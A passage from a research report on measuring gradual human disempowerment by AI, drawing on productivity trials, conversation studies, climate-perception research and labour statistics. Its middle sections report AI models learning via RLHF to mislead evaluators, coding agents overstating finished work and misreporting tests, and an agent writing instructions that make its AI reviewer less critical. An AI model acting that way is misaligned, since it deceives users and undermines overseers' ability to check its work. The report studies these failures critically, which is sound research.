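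Without a reliable figure for the true effect, METR also could not repeat its most interesting finding, which was how far programmers' own estimates were from that effect. It still warned that these estimates can be quite unreliable. Within about a year, the spread of AI had weakened the best method of finding out how much AI was helping. If Rush is right that heavy users may lose their skills, even volunteers willing to work without AI will eventually no longer show how people worked before it.

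METR is considering several remedies, including shorter and better-paid experiments and tasks chosen by the researchers. It could also assign each programmer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop programmers from choosing tasks that suit them, but it would probably drive away more volunteers. Data from whole companies require no volunteers, but they make it harder to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes.

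The second trial provides little evidence of how well a society would measure AI's effects if it planned to. But METR's experience suggests that if a government wants to keep some benefits offices without AI for comparison, it should set them up before staff come to see working without AI as a hardship.

### Answers trained to win approval

Programmers can at least find out whether their code runs, but people often have to judge an AI system's answer by reading it. Developers have used such judgements to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score highly on those predictions. If people sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer to a clumsy right one, this training may reward the model for being convincing.

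Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now well out of date. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of the programs, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose these tests because people checking programs in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

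The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program, and both earned more for correct verdicts. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
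|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the higher approval. The reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs were harder to read but better at passing the kind of test a person in a hurry would write. In one example, the later model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58 percent of the full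 set, but programs like it usually failed the evaluator's first test.

This bears on the dispute between Christiano and Ngo about independent checks. The programming model passed the evaluators' tests, which it had never seen in training, because they resembled the tests it had trained on. The full set, which averaged 34 tests written by people without a time limit, exposed the faults. A new check may therefore be of little use if it closely resembles the old one. For example, a city whose software had learned to score well on one satisfaction survey should not expect to learn much from a second. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

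Adding observers would not necessarily correct the errors. Suppose three readers judge each answer separately, each with the same chance of being wrong on every question, and the majority decides. At the first reading model's error rate before RLHF, 42.9 percent, the majority would be wrong 39 percent of the time. At the rate after RLHF, 58.5 percent, it would be wrong 63 percent of the time. Voting reduces errors only if readers are right more than half the time, so it adds errors when the same argument has misled most of them. Real readers vary more than this, and they could do better by discussing the evidence instead of just voting.

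An automatic probe, a simple program that looks for signs of a fault in a model's internal activity, did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment. The same method had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately sabotaged. Other researchers have given evaluators AI assistants that criticise an answer, generate tests or argue the opposite case. Wen and colleagues note that most of those studies did not include subtle, misleading errors, so it is unclear how useful such help would be where people need it most.

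The experiment also leaves out most of what a society can do about a wrong answer. Its evaluators worked alone under a time limit and could only mark an answer as right or wrong. The correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people with no time limit, so readers with more time could find the mistakes. In ordinary use, a bad program may also crash, and the seller's competitors have a reason to point out its faults. Mistakes are harder to correct when nobody can establish the right answer, such as whether a police force has made a city safer.

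### How fast unusual weather becomes normal

People can check an AI system's answer against a passage in front of them, but to notice a slow change they have to compare the present with a past they may remember poorly. Climate researchers have studied this problem on a much larger scale than is possible in a laboratory.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues examined 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared them with the local temperature and its history since 1981. People wrote more about unusual temperatures, but where the same unusual cold had returned for more than five years, it no longer prompted extra posts. People seemed to judge the weather against what they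 had experienced two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

The researchers also measured how positive or negative people's posts were when they didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on the weather without becoming comfortable with it. Christiano similarly predicted that in a failing transition, many people would have a vague sense that something was wrong.

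A baseline that moves with experience can hide a slow change of any size. If a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year's weather with the weather five years earlier, it will always seem 0.25°C too warm, even after 80 years, when the place has warmed by 4°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections and found that 26 percent of years in this century would seem cooler than what people were used to by then.

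Faster change is easier to notice. At 0.5°C a year, the same five-year comparison would show a difference of 2.5°C. If AI transforms a public service within three years, most of its users will remember the old one, but if the change takes thirty years, hardly anyone will be comparing the service with the original.

Comments on Twitter are an imperfect measure of what people notice, because someone may notice a heatwave but have nothing new to say about it. The study also concerns average temperatures, and people may find floods and storms harder to get used to. More importantly, meteorologists compare each year with a fixed period, and their records clearly show the warming, so a society does not have to rely on people's memories of the weather. These records do not guarantee the public attention that Moore and colleagues think governments often need before they act, but they let people who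 doubt their impressions check them. Institutions adopting AI would need similar records from before the change, such as how often officials overruled a decision or how long a new law took to reach claimants.

### Graphs that make a slow change look sudden

The format of such records also affects how much change people see in them. In a 2025 paper, *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 Americans 80 years of data about an imaginary town with cold winters. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures. The other saw a graph of a binary measure, whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs.

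People who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They even perceived a larger change in temperature than the people who had seen the temperatures. The climate ratings differed by a similar amount in an experiment with data from five real lakes (7.8 compared with 6.7).

In another experiment, 73 percent of those who saw the lake data said the pattern had a marked break, as did 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had built both datasets from a steady trend, so neither contained a break. They suggest that people read small shifts in temperature as ordinary variation around an average, but see a run of winters without ice as a new state. A statistical model that searched the same kind of data for sudden changes tended to make the same mistake.

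A binary indicator may therefore help people notice a gradual loss of control. An agency might report each year whether its staff could still process all claims for a week with the AI switched off. But the illusion of a sudden break could mislead people about the cause. Someone who sees a break in 2031 may blame that year's new minister or new model for a decline that began much earlier. Also reporting the average number of cases each staff member handled would reduce this risk.

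Liu and colleagues measured how seriously people took a trend but did not test whether they would act on it. A rating of climate impact has no correct value, so the experiments did not show that the lake graph made people more accurate. Participants spent only about two minutes on each experiment and saw the complete graph at once, whereas people living through a change receive the data one year at a time and may get used to a lake that no longer freezes. In public debate, opponents could draw the graph differently, and statisticians could test whether the supposed break was real.

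### The smoke-filled room and the fire alarm

People may notice a danger and still do nothing because those around them are doing nothing. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke filled the room, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico.

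According to the essay *Bystander Apathy*, 75 percent of people who were alone reported the smoke. When three participants sat together, someone reported it only 38 percent of the time. When one participant sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who had been told to ignore the smoke, the rate was 10 percent.

If each of the three participants had behaved as people did when alone, at least one would have raised the alarm 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.25³). The observed rate of 38 percent is strong evidence that people in groups do not act independently. CNM reports that this rate represents three groups out of eight, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 9 and 75 percent.

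Psychologists suggest that each person may leave it to somebody else to act, or may take the others' calm as a sign that the smoke is harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stressed the fear of looking foolish in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he says that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but is useful because everybody hears it and can therefore leave without embarrassment.

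Yudkowsky argued that no comparable signal would announce the approach of AGI, so people would have to act without one. The conclusion quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) is that those who waited would at best act too late to help much, and on average would not act until it was essentially over. His argument is mainly about agreement, since everyone in the room can see the smoke but nobody knows whether the others consider it a reason to leave.

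In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, criticised the fire-alarm argument as the wrong way to think about public discussion of AI. She thought people can overcome a group's inaction without one unmistakable signal, because evidence and open discussion can shift opinion gradually. The Federal Reserve's interest rate cuts in 2007 give her view some support, because it made them without waiting for economists to agree on a recession. Watching for economic trouble was its officials' job, so they did not need anyone's permission to worry.

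The remedy depends on why people stay seated. If they take one another's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, better evidence should get them moving, but if they are afraid of embarrassment, it may do little until a respected person speaks first. The smoke experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict that groups will respond less than individuals.

Field evidence also suggests that groups are not always passive. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. Somebody intervened about 90 percent of the time, and intervention was most likely when the most bystanders were present. Each person need not have been more willing to help in a crowd, since sixteen bystanders who each had a 13 percent chance of stepping in would together reach a rate of about 90 percent. A fight is easier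 to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent, and a slowly failing transition would probably be more like the smoke.

Latané and Darley tested strangers over a few minutes, whereas a society has years to talk, and it has newspapers, courts and inspectors whose job is to investigate possible dangers. But some of its members may have an interest in appearing calm. The experimenters' two assistants cut the share of participants who reported the smoke from 75 to 10 percent just by sitting still, without offering any arguments or evidence. Managers in the asbestos industry had evidence to offer as well, since they could point to cleaner factories.

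## What records of AI in use reveal

Companies that run AI systems have records of millions of people using those systems for their own purposes, whereas in an experiment the researcher chooses the task and the time limit. Researchers can use these records to estimate how often something goes wrong and whether that is becoming more common. But the records cover only what people type and what the system does in reply.

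### Disempowerment in single conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

A person is "situationally disempowered", as the term is used here, to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not match her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the land is worthless scrub, talk her into ranking jobs above the wildlife she cares about, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so the term does not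 cover someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars.

A transcript rarely shows what a user really values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. They compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, which can be harmful or harmless depending on how the doctor behaves.

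To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each kind of distortion. If Claude failed to correct a wrong statistic, for example, the potential for distorted beliefs was mild, and if it confirmed a delusion, the potential was severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its own summary:

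| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The averages also combine subjects with very different rates. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of the total.

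In the researchers' comparison, over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones. That is close enough to show that most conversations are harmless, but the rate for the rarest category remains uncertain. Moderate potential to distort beliefs is about five times as common as severe potential. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the severe group would not belong there. These errors would not lower the 95 percent figure, because each would be only one level off. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

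The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In about one of every 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about one of every 5,600, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

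### Whether it is becoming more common

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

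The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened gradually over several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or a different group of users may have begun leaving ratings.

Better models alone could produce such a rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 500 to complain about basic errors and 20 that have disempowerment potential. A new model then makes fewer errors, and the complaints fall to 100 a month. If the other numbers stay the same, the 20 conversations with disempowerment potential now make up 3.3 percent of the 600 rated, up from 2 percent. The trend is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not establish that Claude was disempowering more people.

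### Why approval can mislead

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted, or judged somebody, against their own values. This is partly a result of the method, because expressions of regret are one of the main signs used to identify such cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average.

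Ratings can therefore mislead. People may rate a message before they know the result of sending it, and someone whom an assistant has convinced of a conspiracy is unlikely to report a problem, because she thinks the conversation went well. But high approval does not always indicate a mistake, because, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, some people may want to hand over certain decisions.

Approval matters more if developers train on it. The researchers tested this with 360 invented conversations that invited disempowering answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers used a preference model (a model that developers train to predict which answers are better) to choose among them. This did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The result is milder than the raw ratings suggest, but it also means ordinary training may do little to remove the problem.

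Sharma and colleagues link single conversations to society-wide disempowerment through competition. They expect people to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with AI systems themselves. Work done with AI that reflects its users' values less well could displace work that reflects them better if it is faster and cheaper, and the economy and culture would then drift away from what people want. The researchers add that society-wide disempowerment could also happen without much individual disempowerment. In the imagined pension office, for example, no official holds a false belief or acts against his values, so conversation records would look healthy until parliament tried to change the rules.

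### Work that looks finished

User approval is also a weak check when people hand over a whole task and see only the result. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt drew mostly on his use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. He found that they often oversold their work, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not.

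In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it while it was running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. The existing tests passed because they tested code that had not changed. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had carried out the restructuring, the model replied that it had not.

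Greenblatt calls the general pattern apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to make work look good rather than do it well. He suspects it is a collection of habits that earned high scores in training, where developers reward a model for how well its work appears to have gone. He does not think the models are planning sabotage or lying in an obviously deliberate way.

If this is right, the behaviour should be worst on tasks that are hard to check. A model that skips part of a task loses marks if a program tests every part, but if nobody can easily tell whether that part is good, silently leaving it out may score better than trying and visibly failing. Greenblatt did find that the models tended to skip the trickier parts, where success was harder to verify. The experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing, also support this.

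This is one expert's experience with particular models, and he says he uses them in an unusual way. He gives them very hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time, which probably makes the problem more common and easier to see. He expects people who work closely with an AI on routine programming to encounter it much less often. Some of his examples could result from a lack of ability rather than misalignment.

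### Why AI reviewers only partly help

Greenblatt also had other copies of the model review the work. They caught many of the problems but were easy to influence. When the working model wrote the reviewer's instructions, it sometimes included an instruction to be less critical. Some reviewers mistook a cheat for a real achievement after reading a misleading write-up, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for exactly that kind of cheating. As a result, a run that cheated could get a better review than an honest run that achieved more. Checks he designed for his own tasks solved about 80 percent of one problem and half of another.

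Barak's hope that AI systems can monitor one another depends on the monitors not colluding. In Greenblatt's experience, monitors can fail without colluding because they accept what they read as true.

Greenblatt nevertheless expects rapid improvement. He gave about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for these. Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy their customers. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist where experts disagree and no program can test the answer. If he is right on both counts, complaints will fall first where people can check the work, and that fall will be little evidence about the work they cannot check.

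### What the developers' own documents said

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing its abilities and safety test results. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made the models seem very well aligned, which did not match his experience. In the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin". Greenblatt guessed that the improvement was modest, based only on public evidence (the card and an update to Anthropic's risk report). He noted that the model still cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, much like its predecessors.

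A developer's favourable card and an expert's complaints can both be accurate if they cover different work. Suppose a model oversells its work on 2 percent of routine tasks and 50 percent of very hard ones. A developer whose tests include one hard task in a hundred will measure a rate of about 2.5 percent, while a user who sets hard tasks half the time will see 26 percent. Greenblatt thinks differences in use explain part of the gap. He also suspects that Anthropic has tuned its models to its own measures, and that commercial incentives may have made its description of them too favourable. He does not claim to know how much each factor contributes.

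Newer cards address the problem more openly. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. OpenAI also cites recent cards from both companies as evidence that models in training reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. It warns that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, so its written reasoning is not a reliable measure of the tendency.

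### Later measurements

Smyth and colleagues tested Greenblatt's idea on twelve newer models. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, in which they had hidden up to four defects. Logs showed which files each agent had opened, and a file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it.

In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80 percent of those runs, it gave a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the hidden defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. More capable models were no more likely to disclose incomplete work. Agents made to share the work with other agents opened every file more often, but the reports on at least 83 percent of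 their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

These figures do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The researchers used only five tasks and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The test was also not completely independent, since the researchers thank Greenblatt for discussions that shaped it. They did not include Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so their results cannot show whether the problem has shrunk as he forecast.

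Records of real programming work are a better guide to how often AI agents misreport their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined a random sample of 435 reports by coding agents on their own work. In 37 percent of them, at least one claim either conflicted with the agent's own log or went beyond what the log supported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

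The same researchers separately studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the fault. In one case, an agent had reported fixing a database, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. Resolving such a case took an average of about four more messages from the user and 13 minutes of computer time. Both figures are modest, but they cover only cases that somebody noticed.

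The same limitation affects the evidence on trends. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 programming sessions, using developers' objections to identify problems. Smyth and colleagues report that agents' inaccurate accounts of their own work made up about 23 percent of the problems, and Yang and colleagues add that this share has grown. It could have grown because agents misreport more often, developers have become better at catching them, or other faults have become rarer. People also discover some false reports only later. In a user's post paraphrased in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, and the user later found that it had missed one.

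Yang and colleagues also had a current model, GPT-6 Astra, compare each claim in a report with the agent's log. When they told it which kinds of false claim to look for, it scored 93 percent on a combined measure of how well it identified faithful and unfaithful reports. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 80 percent. Greenblatt likewise found that reviewers did better when he told them what to look for. Where logs record every action, people may therefore be able to catch most false reports with little effort. But a log of an agent opening a mathematical proof does not show whether the agent judged the proof correctly.

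### What the records leave out

The record of a conversation usually ends before the conversation has had any consequences. If Claude tells a user that her partner is manipulative and she leaves him, the transcript doesn't show whether the judgement was fair or how she feels a year later about leaving. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see dependence build up over months. They recommend interviews with users and studies that follow people across many conversations.

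Outsiders also have little access to the data. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of it. In spring 2026 it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each design a study of about 250,000 conversations, and promised not to block unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential work in over half of conversations and set the direction themselves in nearly three quarters. This is some evidence that users are not passively giving up control.

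The groups saw only categories and percentages, because Claude read the conversations for them. If a badly worded question led Claude to miscategorize conversations, nobody could check the originals. The Stanford researchers refined their categories on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations (*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, 2026). But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading results on the Claude data. Researchers who want to read the conversations can use WildChat instead, as *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) did with a sample of 100,000. Those conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly involve models that developers have since replaced.

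Even complete records of AI use would not show what people would have done without AI. A user who asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend, who could have agreed with her just as readily. To find out whether Claude makes matters worse, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it, which is why Sharma and colleagues also call for randomised trials.

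METR is trying to fill a similar gap in its study of programmers by having Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. In early results, Claude's estimates correlated with the known times from an earlier METR study. That is encouraging, but the estimates could still be consistently too high or too low. In METR's first trial, the programmers' forecasts also correlated with the actual times, but the programmers were wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

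## What economic statistics and opinion surveys can show

Conversation records show what an AI system did for its users, but the transition will also affect people who never use one. National statistics and surveys cover these people too, and some go back decades, so researchers can compare current results with earlier ones. But governments designed most of them to track welfare, and the data include much less about people's ability to steer what happens.

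### Indicators of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. The first column of the table lists the main ones. The other two columns contain inferences about how well existing data cover them.

| Proposed indicator | Closest existing data | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
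| Labour's share of GDP | Official series going back decades | Self-employed people's income mixes pay and profit |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | None, because national accounts credit AI's earnings to its owners | Any split between an AI system and the staff who work with it is partly arbitrary |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending without supervision | Surveys of how many firms use AI | A manager who approves every recommendation unread still counts as the decision-maker |
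| Share of widely consumed content made by people | Estimates from detection software | People edit AI text, and newer models may evade the detectors |
| Complexity of legislation | Page and word counts | A short law that leaves the details to a model looks simple |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Lists of AI systems that some governments publish | A list does not show how far officials rely on a system |

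A US Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI is the nearest thing to a count of AI decisions. According to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, 3.7 percent of firms said they did in September 2023. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Bureau changed the question in November 2025, so the new wording could explain a jump at that point. The headline figure also counts a bank that uses AI to draft letters the same as one that lets AI set its customers' credit limits.

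If officials overrule 1 percent of an AI system's recommendations, that figure alone does not show whether the system is very accurate or the officials have stopped reading the recommendations. An agency could find out by mixing in some that it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officials catch.

The cultural indicator depends on whether researchers count the articles published or how often people read them. Suppose AI writes 900 of 1,000 new articles, each with 10 readers, while the 100 written by people have 1,000 readers each. AI then writes 90 percent of the articles but accounts for only about 8 percent of the reading. Kulveit and colleagues specify "widely-consumed" content, which is the better choice, but technology companies hold most of the data on what people read and watch.

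Legislation was growing more complex long before AI, so its length alone is weak evidence of AI's effect. AI could also make a long law easier to understand by explaining it, though citizens would then depend on the explanation. A more direct test would be to ask officials to explain a benefits decision without help from the system that made it.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers often have no external standard for judging whether an institution still serves people. They also don't settle how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, or at what level the loss of influence becomes critical. Even a perfectly accurate data series could therefore show human involvement falling without showing when the decline should cause concern.

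### Growth and labour's share of income

GDP measures the value of what an economy produces, regardless of who directs the production or receives the income. People would expect fast growth if the transition were going well, but Kulveit and colleagues also expect it in relative disempowerment, where much of the activity might eventually consist of building computing infrastructure for purposes that don't matter to any human. A year of rapid growth is therefore almost no evidence of which one is happening.

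Labour's share of income can show a change that growth and wage figures do not. If an economy produces 100 units and labour receives 60 percent, workers earn 60. If output then triples and labour's share falls to 30 percent, they earn 90. Their earnings have risen by half, but they would have earned 180 if their share had stayed at 60 percent.

A fall in labor's share of income would not prove disempowerment. If most households owned stock in AI companies, they could lose wages but gain dividends, and their spending would still influence what the economy produces. They would lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to strike, but judging how much had changed overall would require data on ownership. Labor's share may also recover, as Allen found it did in Britain after 1840.

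A stable labour share is not fully reassuring either, because a company could keep paying its managers well while they approve whatever its software recommends. The share measures how much of the economy's income goes to people for their work, and only indirectly how much those people decide.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Employment figures for particular groups can reveal job losses much sooner than national totals can. The best-documented case is that of young people in occupations "exposed" to AI, meaning that language models could do many of the tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure.

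Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

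About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment among young workers fell by only 2 percent, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines occurred mainly in occupations whose tasks people hand over to Claude entirely, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

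Such a change would barely affect national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups, so an 11 percent fall in employment among those young workers would remove at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs. If those jobs paid average wages and all the savings became profit, labour's share of income would drop by less than 0.4 percentage points. Over the same period, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

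Comparing successive versions of the study also makes the gap seem to have grown faster than it did. The first version, in August 2025, gave a 13 percent decline and a later one gave 16 percent, both after adjusting for events at individual firms. The 19 percent figure does not include that adjustment. Without it, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months, not the six points between 13 and 19 percent.

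### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it is premature to blame AI, because the same occupations moved to working from home. Supervising juniors is harder at a distance, and so is learning from colleagues, so remote work may lead employers to favor experienced applicants. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom for both. Across occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77.

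Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

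The timing gives their explanation some support. The Harvard economist David Deming discusses their paper in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, and points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) also think AI is unlikely to have caused the pattern in the payroll data, and other economists have pointed to the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022.

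Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups of workers aged 22 to 25 at a set of firms ADP has covered since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points | 11 to 25 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 points | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
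| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 points | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for remote work makes only a modest difference to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results, even with remote-work data supplied by Lambert and Schindler. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires. They conclude that the two teams disagree because their data differ. ADP records whom a firm pays and how old they are, whereas Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and judged who was junior from the job and the person's work history.

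The most informative occupations rank high on either AI exposure or suitability for remote work, but not both. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are quite exposed to AI but mostly cannot work from home. In the ADP data, young workers in exposed occupations like these also fared worse, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The education result weakens the case against explanations other than AI more than it first appears to, because it has two opposite readings. Pandemic school closures may have left graduates less prepared, in which case adjusting for education removes a false signal. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and the adjustment would then remove part of AI's effect. Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations, so there are few similar occupations to compare.

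The early start of the decline is also partly explained by the end of a pandemic boom in exposed occupations. By November 2022, their relative position had only returned to its level of 2018 and 2019. It then fell by about 17 more points, which the end of the boom does not explain.

### How large the gap is nationally

The gap may be much smaller outside ADP's client firms. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau, it fell behind by only 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. The Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain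 some of the difference.

Young people may have found jobs at firms that the ADP sample misses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that automation's job losses appear before the jobs it creates, and compares employment at established American firms with employment at later entrants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their results changed little when they let firms enter and leave their sample, but few firms in it have fewer than ten employees, so it could still miss many start-ups.

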